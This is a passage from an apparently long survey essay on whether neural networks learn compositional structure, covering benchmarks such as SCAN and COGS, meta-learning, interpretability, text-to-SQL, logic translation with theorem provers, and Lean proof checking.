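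Tests of commonsense knowledge have since become more specific. *FrameBench* (September 2026) tests the background knowledge that a verb brings to mind. "Fire" suggests an employer and a lost job in one sentence, and a weapon and a target in another. Models answer multiple-choice questions in English or Japanese about what each sentence implies. Their scores depend strongly on their size, the language, and whether they reason before answering. A model that does worse in Japanese may know the relevant fact but fail to use it when reading the sentence.

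### What passing and failing can show

A critic can consistently accept that models now pass many of these tests and deny that they understand language. Even if understanding a sentence requires drawing certain inferences, a system might draw them without understanding it. But Saba's 2023 argument needed more than this, because he presented the failures as signs of a limit that no language model could overcome. Once a model has overcome that limit for scope, he needs either a different limit or a reason independent of the test to discount the success.

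A flawed test can make a model seem better or worse at inference than it is. A model can pass because it associates "race car" with "fast", or fail because it checks whether a claim is true when the question is about what someone believes. Anyone who dismisses the successes as superficial should examine the failures just as carefully.

The remaining failures don't look like a fixed limit. On tests with invented words, the smallest models scored close to chance and larger ones did better. A one-line instruction greatly improved the answers about belief. The strongest candidate for a persistent weakness is keeping track of what other people know, although the evidence dates from early 2026.

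Saba's argument about reliability is better. He wrote that a program that turns a question into a database query has to get everything right, because any mistake about scope can produce a wrong answer. GPT-4 scored 96% on the larger set of sentences, so it misread about one in 25, but the people in the smaller test misread one in ten.

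## Tests of whether neural networks acquire compositional structure

Language models are trained on so much text that it is hard to be sure any sentence combines its parts in a way that is new to them. Researchers therefore often test compositional generalization, the correct handling of new combinations of familiar parts, by training networks on small artificial languages and holding back chosen combinations. Fodor and Pylyshyn's 1988 argument counts against today's models only if training can't give a network compositional structure, and these tests bear directly on that premise.

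### SCAN and the word "jump"

*Generalization without Systematicity* (Lake and Baroni, 2017) introduced SCAN, the best-known of these tests. A network reads a command in simplified English and must produce the matching actions. "Jump twice" becomes JUMP JUMP, and "jump left" becomes LTURN JUMP. The language has 13 words and 20,910 commands.

Lake and Baroni trained recurrent networks, which read one word at a time and were standard before transformers. They divided the commands into training and test sets in several ways:

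| Held back from training | Example of a test command | Best average score |
|---|---|---|
| A random fifth of all commands | jump opposite right after walk around right thrice | 99.8% |
| Commands that take more than 22 actions | jump around left twice and walk opposite right thrice | 20.8% |
| Every command that combines "turn left" with other words | turn left thrice | 90.3% |
| Every command that combines "jump" with other words | jump twice | 1.2% |

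The networks did very well on a random selection of new commands, but almost none could carry out the command "jump twice", even though they had learned what "jump" means and what "twice" does to "walk", "run" and "look".

The networks did much better with "turn left" because its action also appears in the translations of other commands. "Walk left", for example, becomes LTURN WALK, so LTURN appeared in many training sequences. JUMP appeared only as the translation of a one-word command. In Frege's terms, the training data presented "jump" only in isolation, and nothing in it showed that "jump" was the same sort of word as "walk". When Lake and Baroni added longer commands with "jump" to the training set, the score rose to 38.3% with eight commands and 88.4% with 32, which is more examples than a learner that had worked out the rule for "twice" would have needed.

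Even networks that scored well failed unexpectedly on some commands. One that had nearly mastered "turn left" could carry out "jump right and turn left twice" but not "jump right and turn left".

*Jump to better conclusions* (2018) argued that SCAN does not necessarily test strong generalization. *Rearranging the Familiar* (2018), a follow-up by the team behind SCAN, tested networks on new combinations of words they had already seen in other combinations, such as "jump around right". According to *Compositionality decomposed* (2019), this version produced considerably more evidence of systematic behaviour, but the team still concluded that the networks did not learn compositionally.

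Other researchers changed the networks. Russin and colleagues describe a design with two separate channels, one that decides which word of the command to attend to next and one that translates that word into an action. The first channel can learn the routine for "twice" from "walk twice", and the second can learn "jump" from the bare command, so "jump twice" contains nothing new for either channel. This network scored 78.4% on the "jump" test, and a similar one scored 98.8%. Neither network contained explicit symbols, but people designed the separation between structure and content, so these results don't show that training alone can produce that separation.

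### COGS and the hedgehog

SCAN covers only a tiny part of English. Kim and Linzen (2020), in *COGS*, wanted a test closer to ordinary language, so they asked networks to translate English sentences into logical formulas. "A hedgehog ate the cake" becomes

\*cake(x₄); hedgehog(x₁) AND eat.agent(x₂, x₁) AND eat.theme(x₂, x₄).

Here x₁ is the hedgehog, x₂ is the eating and x₄ is the cake. The numbers give each word's position in the sentence, counting from zero, and the star stands for "the". In training, "hedgehog" appears only as a subject, but in the test the network has to translate sentences such as "The baby liked the hedgehog".

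Kim and Linzen trained networks on 24,155 examples and tested them on 1,000 sentences for each of 21 kinds of new combination. The networks got 96% to 99% right on new sentences of familiar kinds. On the new combinations, they averaged between 16% and 35%, and a transformer did best.

Most of the correct answers involved a familiar word in a familiar structure. The networks almost always failed when the structure was new. For example, they had seen "Noah ate the cake on the plate" but couldn't translate "The cake on the table burned", where "the cake on the table" is the subject. They had also seen clauses nested up to two deep ("Emma said that Noah knew that the cat danced"), but the transformer got essentially none of the deeper ones right. People can understand three to five levels of such nesting.

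*ReCOGS* (2023) argued that COGS, which is meant to test meaning, tests whether a network can reproduce formulas in one particular format, and that incidental details of the format strongly affect the scores. For instance, the correct output for "A cat smiled" is cat(x₁) AND smile.agent(x₂, x₁). If a network wrote x₇ instead of x₁ throughout, the formula would mean the same thing, but COGS would mark it wrong.

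This is a good objection to the scoring, but numbering doesn't explain most of the failures with deep nesting. Kim and Linzen found that only 0.5% of those errors had the right structure and the wrong numbers, while in 90.3% the network ended its output too early.

The easier part of COGS requires a network to put a familiar word in a familiar structure. *Compositional Generalization Requires Compositional Parsers* (2022) points out that this amounts to filling in a fixed template. A network could therefore do well on most of COGS without being able to build new structures.

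### A network that practised composing

Lake and Baroni, who created SCAN, reported in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (2023) that they had met Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge. They trained a small transformer with 1.4 million weights on 100,000 exercises, each with its own made-up grammar, rather than on one language. In each exercise, the network read a few examples of words and their meanings and then practiced interpreting new combinations. This kind of training is called meta-learning because the network learns how to learn from examples.

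Lake and Baroni then gave the same test to the network and to 25 people. The meanings were rows of coloured circles. In one version, "wif" meant green, "dax" red and "lug" blue, and three other words worked as functions:

- "fep" repeats the colour before it three times, so "dax fep" is red, red, red.
- "blicket" puts the colour after it between two copies of the colour before it, so "wif blicket dax" is green, red, green.
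- "kiki" swaps what comes before it with what comes after it, so "dax kiki lug" is blue, red.

To interpret "wif blicket dax kiki lug", one works out that "wif blicket dax" is green, red, green, then puts the blue of "lug" in front of it. The participants had to infer the meanings of these words from 14 examples. They answered correctly 80.7% of the time, and the network 82.4% of the time. The network's weights did not change during the test, so it had to use the examples as it read them.

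The network also made some of the same kinds of mistake as people, but this is less impressive because Lake and Baroni had included such mistakes in its training at about the rate people made them. The results on the older tests are better evidence. An ordinary transformer got 99.27% of the "jump" commands in SCAN wrong, while one trained by the new method got 0.22% wrong. On the 18 kinds of COGS sentence that put familiar words into familiar structures, the error rate fell from 6.08% to 0.87%. But the method got everything wrong on SCAN's longer sequences and on the three kinds of COGS sentence with new structures.

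### What the practice had taught it

Two studies from 2026 examined this network more closely. Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, kept the original examples and changed only the question. The network answered 51 of 100 randomly generated questions correctly regardless of which words stood for which colours, and it always failed on 25. On one question, it was right 76% of the time if the new word meant red but only 41% if it meant yellow, although the colour should make no difference to someone who has understood the rule.

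They also changed how many times a word like "fep" repeats a colour. The network could learn to repeat a colour between two and eight times, as in its practice grammars, but not once or nine times. They also trained a new network without any rules whose output had length four. It could not reliably learn to repeat a colour four times, although it had practised with three and five.

Willkomm, Woydt and colleagues (2026), in *Recombination without composition leads to systematic limits of meta-learned neural networks*, trained their own copy of the network, which scored 95.2% on new questions of the usual kind. Its accuracy fell from 98.4% on two-word questions to 64.5% on eight-word questions, the longest in its training. It scored 16.3% on nine-word questions and below 1% on longer ones.

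Willkomm and colleagues' most revealing test used two functions, one that reverses the order of its arguments and one that keeps it. They gave the network examples of both, including examples of how to combine them, then asked questions that applied the reversing function, the order-preserving function and the reversing function again. When they asked about the inner part and the outer step separately, the network got both right in 98.8% of cases, but it got none of the full questions right. It mostly answered as if all three functions were the reversing one.

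Lake and Baroni had already said that their method works only when a new exercise resembles the ones in training. That limit explains the failures with nine repetitions or nine words, but not the failure to combine the two functions, since the network had practised with questions of that length and rules of that form. The result undermines the claim that the 2023 network has solved the problem of systematicity, but it doesn't show that no network can. Nobody has yet given people the same questions. They might make mistakes too, although it is hard to imagine that they would fail every combination after getting all the parts right.

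### Whether larger models do better

Language models can learn from examples in a prompt without special training to do so. Russin and colleagues suggest that predicting text is itself a form of meta-learning, because the best way to predict the next word is sometimes to pick up a new word or rule from earlier in the passage. *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* supports part of this idea by showing that, after meta-learning, a network could combine rules from the examples in its input to handle combinations of colours and animals missing from those examples.

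A large model's performance can depend heavily on the prompt. Russin and colleagues report that a version of GPT-3 scored 16.7% on a compositional SCAN test with an ordinary prompt and 99.7% with one that led it from easier cases to harder ones. The first score greatly understated what the model could do, but a prompt that guides a model through the steps may also supply some of the composition being tested. GPT-4 scored 58% on the test with coloured circles.

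Fu and Liu (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, trained two openly available models with seven and eight billion weights on the older tests. They compared ordinary training, in which a model imitates the correct answers word by word, with reinforcement learning, in which it tries out whole answers and gets a reward for good ones. The reinforcement learning scores are the better of two versions:

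| | Imitation | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, SCAN with longer sequences | 11.9% | 23.4% |
| Qwen 2.5, SCAN with longer sequences | 18.4% | 22.7% |
| Llama 3.1, COGS | 81.1% | 83.9% |
| Qwen 2.5, COGS | 82.1% | 83.2% |

The COGS scores are far above those of 2020, but the comparison isn't entirely fair. Kim and Linzen's networks were trained only on the training set, whereas Llama and Qwen had already been trained on a large part of the web, where "hedgehog" appears as an object. This pretraining helped much less with SCAN's longer sequences, which remain difficult nine years after Lake and Baroni introduced them. Reinforcement learning mostly made the models better at giving the right answer on the first attempt. When Fu and Liu allowed many attempts, both kinds of training did about equally well. Both models are small and date from 2024, so these scores are weak evidence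 about the leading models of late 2026.

Increasing size alone has had mixed effects in controlled experiments. Kim and Linzen made their transformer five times larger and saw no improvement. Willkomm and colleagues raised a very small network's score from 22.1% to 93.4% by making it four times as wide, but doubling the width again added only about two points.

More data of the same kind may not be enough either. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025) tested models on images that combined familiar properties in new ways, and found that accuracy was 27% to 95% lower than on familiar combinations. Adding more images of the combinations already in the training set did not solve the problem, but more variety helped, even when the total number of images stayed the same. If this is also true of language, the success of large language models may be due as much to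 the variety of their training text as to its amount. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) likewise counts scale as one factor, alongside the right incentives and practice.

### Problems with many steps

Critics often point out that language models become less accurate as problems get longer. In 2023, Nouha Dziri and colleagues reported in *Faith and Fate* that GPT-4 multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly 59% of the time but rarely succeeded with two four-digit numbers. They concluded that transformers solve such problems by matching them to pieces of similar problems from their training data.

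Two years later, Parshin Shojaee and colleagues at Apple tested models that reason in writing before they answer. One of the puzzles in their paper, *The Illusion of Thinking*, was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of discs one at a time without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With n discs, the shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so ten discs need 1,023. The models solved small puzzles and failed completely on large ones, even when the prompt gave the method for solving them.

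Alex Lawsen replied that writing out every move of the largest puzzles would have taken more text than the models could produce, and that some of the study's river-crossing puzzles had no solution. When he asked models for a short program that prints the moves, they did well. Someone who can write such a program has grasped how the solution to a large puzzle is built from the solutions to smaller ones.

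A score that falls as problems get longer is weak evidence that a system doesn't follow rules. If a system applies the right rule at every step but makes a mistake 1% of the time, its chance of getting n steps right is 0.99ⁿ, which is about 90% for ten steps and 37% for a hundred. People doing long sums on paper make mistakes in the same way. Evidence that a system can't compose has to show that it does worse than its accuracy on single steps predicts. The experiment with the two functions meets this standard, because the network got both parts right 98.8% of the time and should have got most of the full questions right, but it got none.

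### Whether anyone can explain what a network does

All these tests examine only a network's behavior. To find out whether it has learned structure or only behaves as if it had, researchers must examine its internal computations, and Saba thinks they will find nothing they can use there. He describes explanation as "inference in reverse", working back from a result to what produced it. He thinks this is possible only if the computation can be inverted or the system keeps a symbolic record of its steps. He argues that a neural network meets neither condition, and that nobody will therefore ever be able to explain what it does.

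His example is a unit in a network that multiplies each of two inputs by a weight, adds the products and gets 0.87. (He also includes the function that a unit normally applies to the sum, which the example doesn't need.) Many combinations give this result:

0.5 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.87

0.3 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.87

Nobody can work out from the number 0.87 alone which inputs and weights produced it, but a symbolic system can keep a tree that shows which numbers it multiplied and added.

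The arithmetic is right, but the same is true of symbolic systems. Someone who is told only that a program's answer was 5 can't tell whether it added 2 and 3 or 1 and 4. The program's answer can be explained because the program kept a record. A researcher can also record every input, weight and intermediate result while a network runs, so the computation doesn't have to be invertible.

Working out what the recorded numbers mean is harder. Saba says that a network's knowledge is buried in billions of weights, "none of which is meaningful on its own". This may well be true of most weights, but larger patterns could still have meaning, just as words have meaning even though most single letters don't.

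Russin and colleagues describe "induction heads", parts of a transformer language model that find an earlier occurrence of the current word and make the word that followed it more likely to come next. If a text has mentioned "Mrs Abernathy" once and "Mrs" appears again, an induction head makes "Abernathy" a more likely continuation. This works even for names that were not in the training data, so it is a simple case of a rule that applies to whatever fills a certain position.

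In 2024, Adly Templeton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic published *Scaling Monosemanticity*, a search for meaningful patterns in the model Claude 3 Sonnet. They trained a second network to break down the model's internal vectors into a few items from a very large dictionary. With a dictionary that contains (1, 0, 0.5) and (0, 1, 0), for example, one can write

(2, 3, 1) = 2 × (1, 0, 0.5) + 3 × (0, 1, 0).

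The researchers then looked at which texts activated each item. One item responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, in several languages and in pictures. When they turned it up far beyond its normal level, Claude began to describe itself as the bridge. Changing the item changed what Claude wrote about, so the label was more than a convenient description.

A year later, Jack Lindsey and colleagues, also at Anthropic, traced how such items affect one another in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Items for Dallas activated items for Texas, and these, together with items for "capital", led the model to answer "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas items with ones for California, the model answered "Sacramento". It had found an intermediate answer and used it in a second step, which the small network with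 the two functions failed to do. The model also had a shortcut that led directly from Dallas to Austin.

These results refute the claim that nobody can explain anything a network does, but they are far from a complete explanation of a language model. Templeton and colleagues found no items for much of the information the model clearly had, such as some of the boroughs of London. Lindsey and colleagues said their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and it works on a simplified copy of the model that may differ from the original. Willkomm and colleagues add that such work has so far explained single tasks, not a whole grammar, and that changing a pattern can have the expected effect without revealing the mechanism the model normally uses. They also cite research suggesting that language models do arithmetic with a collection of rules of thumb instead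 of one coherent method, so even a successful explanation may show that a network has not learned the rule people expected.

### What learned structure would mean for the 1988 dilemma

If researchers find that a language model has learned reusable parts and combines them by rule, Fodor and Pylyshyn would reply that the model implements a symbolic system. They could say that the items for Texas and California are symbols, that the model substitutes one for the other as a symbolic program would, and that the numbers only encode the symbols.

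Goodale and Mascarenhas defend a version of this answer. They imagine a language with only four sentences, aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb, and minds that all understand exactly these four. A list of the sentences would describe what each mind can do, but it would not explain why no mind understands only three of them. The only way to explain this is to say that the sentences consist of a, b and R. In their view, the 1988 challenge was always to explain systematicity, so a network that merely behaves systematically has not met it.

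Russin and colleagues disagree. A successful network *could* be implementing a symbolic system, but Fodor and Pylyshyn assumed that it *must* be, and their argument doesn't prove this. Defining any system that generalizes in the right way as symbolic would make it true, but then the theory that the mind is symbolic would only restate that people generalize, without explaining how. To explain it, the theory has to include a claim about the system's internal workings that could turn out to be false.

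On this view, only research on the internal workings of networks can settle the question, and Russin and colleagues think that networks will probably resemble symbolic systems in some respects and differ in others. The Dallas example fits this expectation. The model has a recognizable intermediate step, as a symbolic program would, but it also has a shortcut that no programmer would have written into a rule for finding capitals. Even if a network implements something symbolic, researchers may still discover something new by studying it, such as how a system can learn this structure.

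Goodale and Mascarenhas demand an explanation about human minds, but an engineer needs only a network that has learned the structure, whatever one calls it.

Training has not guaranteed that a network can combine functions in new ways. Willkomm and colleagues argue that if a network fails to combine two functions, training it on that combination only adds one more to those it has practised. To check this, they propose training on a wider range of grammars and repeating the test. If the failures just move to longer or rarer combinations, the network is still adding to its stock of examples. If it no longer fails on combinations that were never in training, it has learned something that works like a rule.

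## Translating ordinary language into queries, logic and proofs

A language model can translate a sentence into a formal language and leave the exact reasoning to a database, a theorem prover or a proof checker. Such a system uses a neural network to interpret the sentence and compositional symbols to work out what follows. Walid Saba proposed one translation task of this kind as a test of whether a machine understands language.

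### A question about vacations

Some tasks have a right answer, whereas people can disagree about whether a summary is good. Saba's example is a question about how many salespeople in the Chicago branch are now on vacation, which has to be translated into SQL, the standard language for querying databases. He says the translator has "zero degrees of freedom", because any mistake will produce a wrong answer.

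Suppose the company keeps this table of absences, and today is 5 December:

| name | job | branch | reason | first_day | last_day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | sales | Chicago | vacation | 1 Dec | 10 Dec |
| Ben | sales | Chicago | illness | 3 Dec | 7 Dec |
| Cleo | accounts | Chicago | vacation | 1 Dec | 12 Dec |
| Dan | sales | Boston | vacation | 20 Nov | 4 Dec |

A correct query is

```
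SELECT COUNT(*) FROM absences
WHERE job = 'sales' AND branch = 'Chicago' AND reason = 'vacation'
AND first_day <= CURRENT_DATE AND last_day >= CURRENT_DATE
```

The two conditions on the last line translate "now". The database counts the rows that meet every condition. Only Ana's row does, so the answer is 1. SQL is compositional here, because the rows that satisfy "A AND B" depend only on which rows satisfy A and which satisfy B.

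If the translator omits the condition on jobs, the query also counts Cleo and returns 2. If it omits the reason, the query counts Ben and again returns 2. But if it omits the branch, the query still returns 1, because Dan's vacation ended yesterday. So a wrong query can give the right answer, contrary to what Saba says. Execution accuracy, the usual measure of progress, can miss such errors because it only compares the results of the model's query with those of a reference query. *BADGER* (2026) describes a stricter method that runs both queries on several databases, which makes accidental matches rarer.

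The translator also has more freedom than Saba acknowledges. The question doesn't specify whether a sales manager counts as a salesperson or whether parental leave counts as vacation, so the company has to decide.

A single correct query is weak evidence of understanding. According to *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (2026), most early systems relied on templates and hand-written grammars. A program with one template for counting absent employees could answer Saba's question correctly but no other kind of question. A useful test therefore needs many questions about databases that the system hasn't seen.

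### How well models write queries

*GROUND* (2026) gives the sizes of the two best-known collections, Spider and BIRD. The accuracies in the first three rows below come from *Agentic Jackal* (2026), which repeats figures from earlier papers, so the best models of late 2026 may do better.

| Test | Contents | Accuracy of leading systems |
|---|---|---|
| Spider | 10,181 questions about 200 databases | over 90% |
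| BIRD | 12,751 questions about 95 larger databases with messy data | about 73% |
| Spider 2.0 | company tasks with many steps and several dialects of SQL | about 21% |
| EntSQL | company questions that depend on long business documents | 15.9% |

The last score, from June 2026, comes from *EntSQL* (2026), which tested systems on 1,066 questions in English. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, had the best average. Without the documents, no system got more than 0.8% of the hardest group right. Systems did better when the researchers gave them the relevant piece of knowledge than when they had to find it in the documents.

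Some of these low scores reflect missing knowledge of how the data is stored, rather than poor understanding of English. A new employee who speaks perfect English can't count the people on vacation until someone explains how the company records vacations. A result in *Agentic Jackal* looks more like a failure of language. Models translating requests into JQL, the query language of the issue tracker Jira, got over 90% right when the wording was literal but less than 30% right when it was paraphrased. The models had only one attempt at each request, so they couldn't look up how the database stored the things the request mentioned.

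### From English to a theorem prover

A query like Saba's retrieves facts, but answering many questions requires drawing conclusions from general rules. In *LINC*, Olausson, Gu and colleagues (2023) had a language model translate premises and a conclusion into first-order logic, then passed the formulas to the theorem prover Prover9, which returns "true", "false" or "uncertain". Because translations vary, the system makes ten and takes a majority vote.

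In one of their problems, the premises are that a person who reads a book gains knowledge and that Harry read the book "Walden". The conclusion is that Harry gains knowledge. The model wrote:

∀x ∀y (Person(x) ∧ Reads(x, y) ∧ Book(y) → Gains(x, Knowledge))

Reads(Harry, Walden)

Gains(Harry, Knowledge)

The prover answered "uncertain", which is correct for these formulas. The rule applies only to people who read books, and the formulas don't include the facts that Harry is a person and that Walden is a book. Leaving out Book(Walden) was a mistranslation, because the English premise describes "Walden" as a book. The other fact, that Harry is a person, appears nowhere in the premises and is an example of Saba's missing text.

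Once someone adds Person(Harry) and Book(Walden), the prover can finish. It rewrites the rule as a list of alternatives, where ¬ means "not" and ∨ means "or":

¬Person(x) ∨ ¬Reads(x, y) ∨ ¬Book(y) ∨ Gains(x, Knowledge)

It then assumes the opposite of the conclusion, ¬Gains(Harry, Knowledge), and substitutes Harry for x and Walden for y. The assumption excludes the last alternative, and the three facts exclude the others. Since at least one alternative must hold, the assumption is false, and Harry gains knowledge.

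Lost information usually made the system answer "true" or "false" too rarely. On FOLIO, a collection of reasoning problems written by experts, GPT-4 with the prover was right in 93% of the cases where it gave one of those answers, compared with 81% when GPT-4 reasoned step by step in English. But it identified only 60% of the conclusions that were true or false, compared with 75% for step-by-step reasoning. Overall accuracy was about the same, at 72.5% with the prover and 75.3% without it. On ProofWriter, whose short sentences come from a computer program, GPT-4 with the prover scored 98.3%, 26 points more than GPT-4 alone.

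He and Wang (2025), in *When Do Symbolic Solvers Enhance Reasoning in Large Language Models?*, found an even larger contrast using GPT-4o. Zebra puzzles give clues for working out who lives in which house, with which pet and so on. Five houses with five features each allow 120⁵, or nearly 25 billion, arrangements, which a symbolic solver can search without error. Translating such puzzles into a program for a solver raised average accuracy from 28.2% to 71.7%. In EntailmentBank, conclusions depend on facts that the text leaves implicit, and a solver can't use those facts unless the program includes them. Translation lowered accuracy there from 81.8% to 27.4%.

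### How translations go wrong

One translation in the LINC study turned "Nazi German politician" into a single predicate, NaziGermanPolitician. The prover could then not conclude that the man was German, because it treats the name as one symbol with no parts, even though a reader can see the word "German" in it. Fodor and Pylyshyn made the same point about a network node labelled "A & B". Here the constituent is missing from a symbolic formula, so using symbols doesn't help if they lack the right parts.

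Another common mistake was to use one symbol in incompatible ways. If a model writes Summer(July4) for one sentence and Loves(Alex, Summer) for another, "Summer" is a predicate in the first formula and a name in the second, and the prover rejects them. Montague's rules would prevent this because they assign each word its meaning once, but nothing guarantees that a language model will do the same. GPT-4 made syntax errors in 13% of its formulas, most often of this kind. In *Logic-LM*, Pan, Albalak and colleagues (2023) sent a solver's error messages back to the model so that it could correct its formulas. They reported average gains of 39.2% over models that answered directly and 18.4% over models that reasoned step by step.

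Error messages don't help when a formula is well formed but means the wrong thing. Suppose a café gives a discount to anyone who orders either tea or coffee, but not to anyone who orders both. If a model translates "either … or" so that it includes "both", the formulas imply that Ana, who orders tea and coffee, gets the discount and also that she doesn't. From that contradiction, the prover can prove any statement, true or false.

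Canoğlu and Qara (2026), in *Prove What You Can*, traced 41 of their system's 52 wrong corrections to contradictory translations. Their system asks a model for a proof in English, and the prover checks each step separately. It keeps the steps that pass and uses them to look for a proof only if the model has answered "uncertain". These are the average scores of five recent models:

| | FOLIO | ProverQA | ProofWriter |
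|---|---|---|---|
| Steps in English, no prover | 80.9% | 65.0% | 87.0% |
| LINC | 78.0% | 64.8% | 96.4% |
| Logic-LM | 83.1% | 73.9% | 81.6% |
| Canoğlu and Qara's system | 88.4% | 78.8% | 96.8% |

In these tests, 93% of the models' steps passed the check. When the models failed, it was usually because they stopped before reaching the conclusion, so the prover helped mostly by finishing proofs they had begun. Stronger models may need this help less.

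### Whether the formula says what the sentence says

People find this translation hard too. Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026), in *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS*, checked 275 of FOLIO's entries and found that 42.5% had incorrect formulas. Correcting these formulas raised the measured accuracy of Google's Gemma 4 from 50.9% to 74.2%. The experts who wrote FOLIO surely understood their own English sentences, so a wrong formula doesn't prove that its author misunderstood the sentence. That weakens Saba's test as a measure of understanding, although the test is still a good measure of reliability.

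Part of the difficulty is choosing the predicates. "Every student passed some exam" could become any of these:

∀x (Student(x) → ∃y (Exam(y) ∧ Passed(x, y)))

∀x (Student(x) → PassedSomeExam(x))

∀x (Student(x) → ∃y ∃g (Exam(y) ∧ Grade(x, y, g) ∧ Sufficient(g)))

The middle formula's vocabulary can't express which exam a student passed, and only the last formula has a place for grades. Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization*, argue that the sentence itself doesn't determine which vocabulary is right and that the choice depends on how the vocabulary will be used. If so, a translator would still have choices to make even with a complete ontology of the kind Saba wants. They also note that a formula doesn't fix what its symbols mean, since renaming "Cube" as "P₁" changes nothing for a prover.

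Language models translate ordinary language into first-order logic well when they are given the predicates to use. In *Do LLMs Really Struggle at NL-FOL Translation?*, Brunello, Geatti and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's o3-mini the predicates and their meanings. It correctly translated 94% of a set of textbook exercises and 80% of the FOLIO sentences, some of which had faulty reference formulas.

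Researchers can also use a compositional theory of meaning to check the formulas a model produces. *FOL-Proof* (Clark and Katz, 2026) uses a large grammar of English that linguists wrote by hand. For each sentence, the program derives the readings the grammar allows, turns them into formulas and tests whether the model's formula is logically equivalent to one of them. "Every student saw a teacher" has two readings, and the program accepts a formula for either.

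When Clark and Katz let a symbolic reasoner answer only if every translation had passed a check, all its answers were correct. But it answered only 25.5% of the questions in ProofWriter, 70.2% in RuleTaker and 56.7% in PrOntoQA, although all three collections use simple, controlled English. Without the check, the reasoner answered far more of the ProofWriter questions, and 85.2% of its answers were correct. Small models produced the translations, so translations from better models would probably pass more often.

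The grammar also accepted readings that people would not choose. It allowed "Some dog is not brown" to mean that no dog is brown:

¬∃x (Dog(x) ∧ Brown(x))

Its rules show which readings are possible, but they are not enough to choose the intended one, as Saba has argued since his work on quantifier scope.

### What Lean checks

The strongest results of this approach are in mathematics. Lean is a programming language in which people write definitions, statements and proofs, and a small program checks every step. Here is a proof of the inference from "A and B" to A:

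```
theorem first_part (A B : Prop) (h : A ∧ B) : A := h.left
```

The line takes any statements A and B and a proof h of "A ∧ B". The claim, A, comes after the last single colon, and the proof comes after ":=". Lean checks that the left part of h proves A. It would reject h.right, because that part proves B. The rule depends on the structure of "A ∧ B", whatever A and B are about, which is how Fodor and Pylyshyn described symbolic reasoning.

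On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with the company's model Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026). In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026), Zvi Mowshowitz quotes him as saying that he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof consisted of 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities report in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026) that they certified it as correct the next day, after several independent checks. According to Michael Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026), an outside mathematician also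 confirmed the proof with computer checks.

Exact checking matters at this length because an author who made only one mistake per million lines would have about a one in 24 million (e⁻¹⁷) chance of writing 17 million lines without an error. With Lean, an author can find a faulty step and repair it before building on it.

Lean doesn't check whether a formal statement matches the English one. Goldbach's conjecture says that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. Someone could name a theorem "goldbach", forget to require that the two numbers be prime, and prove it by writing each even number n as 0 + n. Lean would accept the proof, because the theorem's name has no effect on the check.

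For the Riemann hypothesis, people can check the match themselves, since the statement is short:

∀s (ζ(s) = 0 ∧ s ∉ {−2, −4, −6, …} → Re(s) = ½)

In words, the real part of s is one half wherever the zeta function ζ(s) equals zero, except at the negative even numbers. A mathematician has to confirm that this is the Riemann hypothesis and that symbols such as ζ have their usual definitions. Lean checks the millions of lines that follow.

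Mathematicians agree on what ζ means, but a company may have to decide what "vacation" means. Even in mathematics, translating a whole body of text is much harder than checking one famous statement. In *Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science* (June 2026), the best models passed only 20.3% of the time when formalizing a logic textbook. Letting models test and revise their work could make more of it compile without making more of it correct, because a compiler detects syntax errors but not mismatches in meaning.

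### What each side can claim

Defenders of symbolic systems can point out that all these cases rely on compositional symbols for the exact reasoning. In the LINC study, models that wrote formulas and then judged the conclusion themselves generally did no better than models that answered directly. The formulas helped only when a prover judged the conclusion instead. Those models date from 2023, but Claude's proof also depends on Lean for its certainty.

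This is good evidence that exact symbols make reasoning reliable, but not that their users must think in them. Mathematicians check their proofs with Lean too, and Frege designed his notation for people who already understood what they wanted to prove.

Defenders of neural networks can reply that nobody built a logical semantics into Claude. It learned to write formal languages through training, as it learned English. A network can now translate sentences into formulas without the rules that Montague's followers wrote by hand. In Canoğlu and Qara's system, the network also proposes most of the proof.

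Fodor and Pylyshyn could answer that a network that does this reliably must have acquired compositional structure. But nobody can infer that from correct formulas alone, because a network might produce them in some other way, just as Evans's two speakers could both understand all hundred sentences by different means.

Saba also wanted to combine machine learning with a module for deduction, so he can welcome these systems. But he would use a symbolic ontology to interpret the sentence rather than the network, as their designers do. His own test can't show which approach is better, because it measures only whether the query is right.
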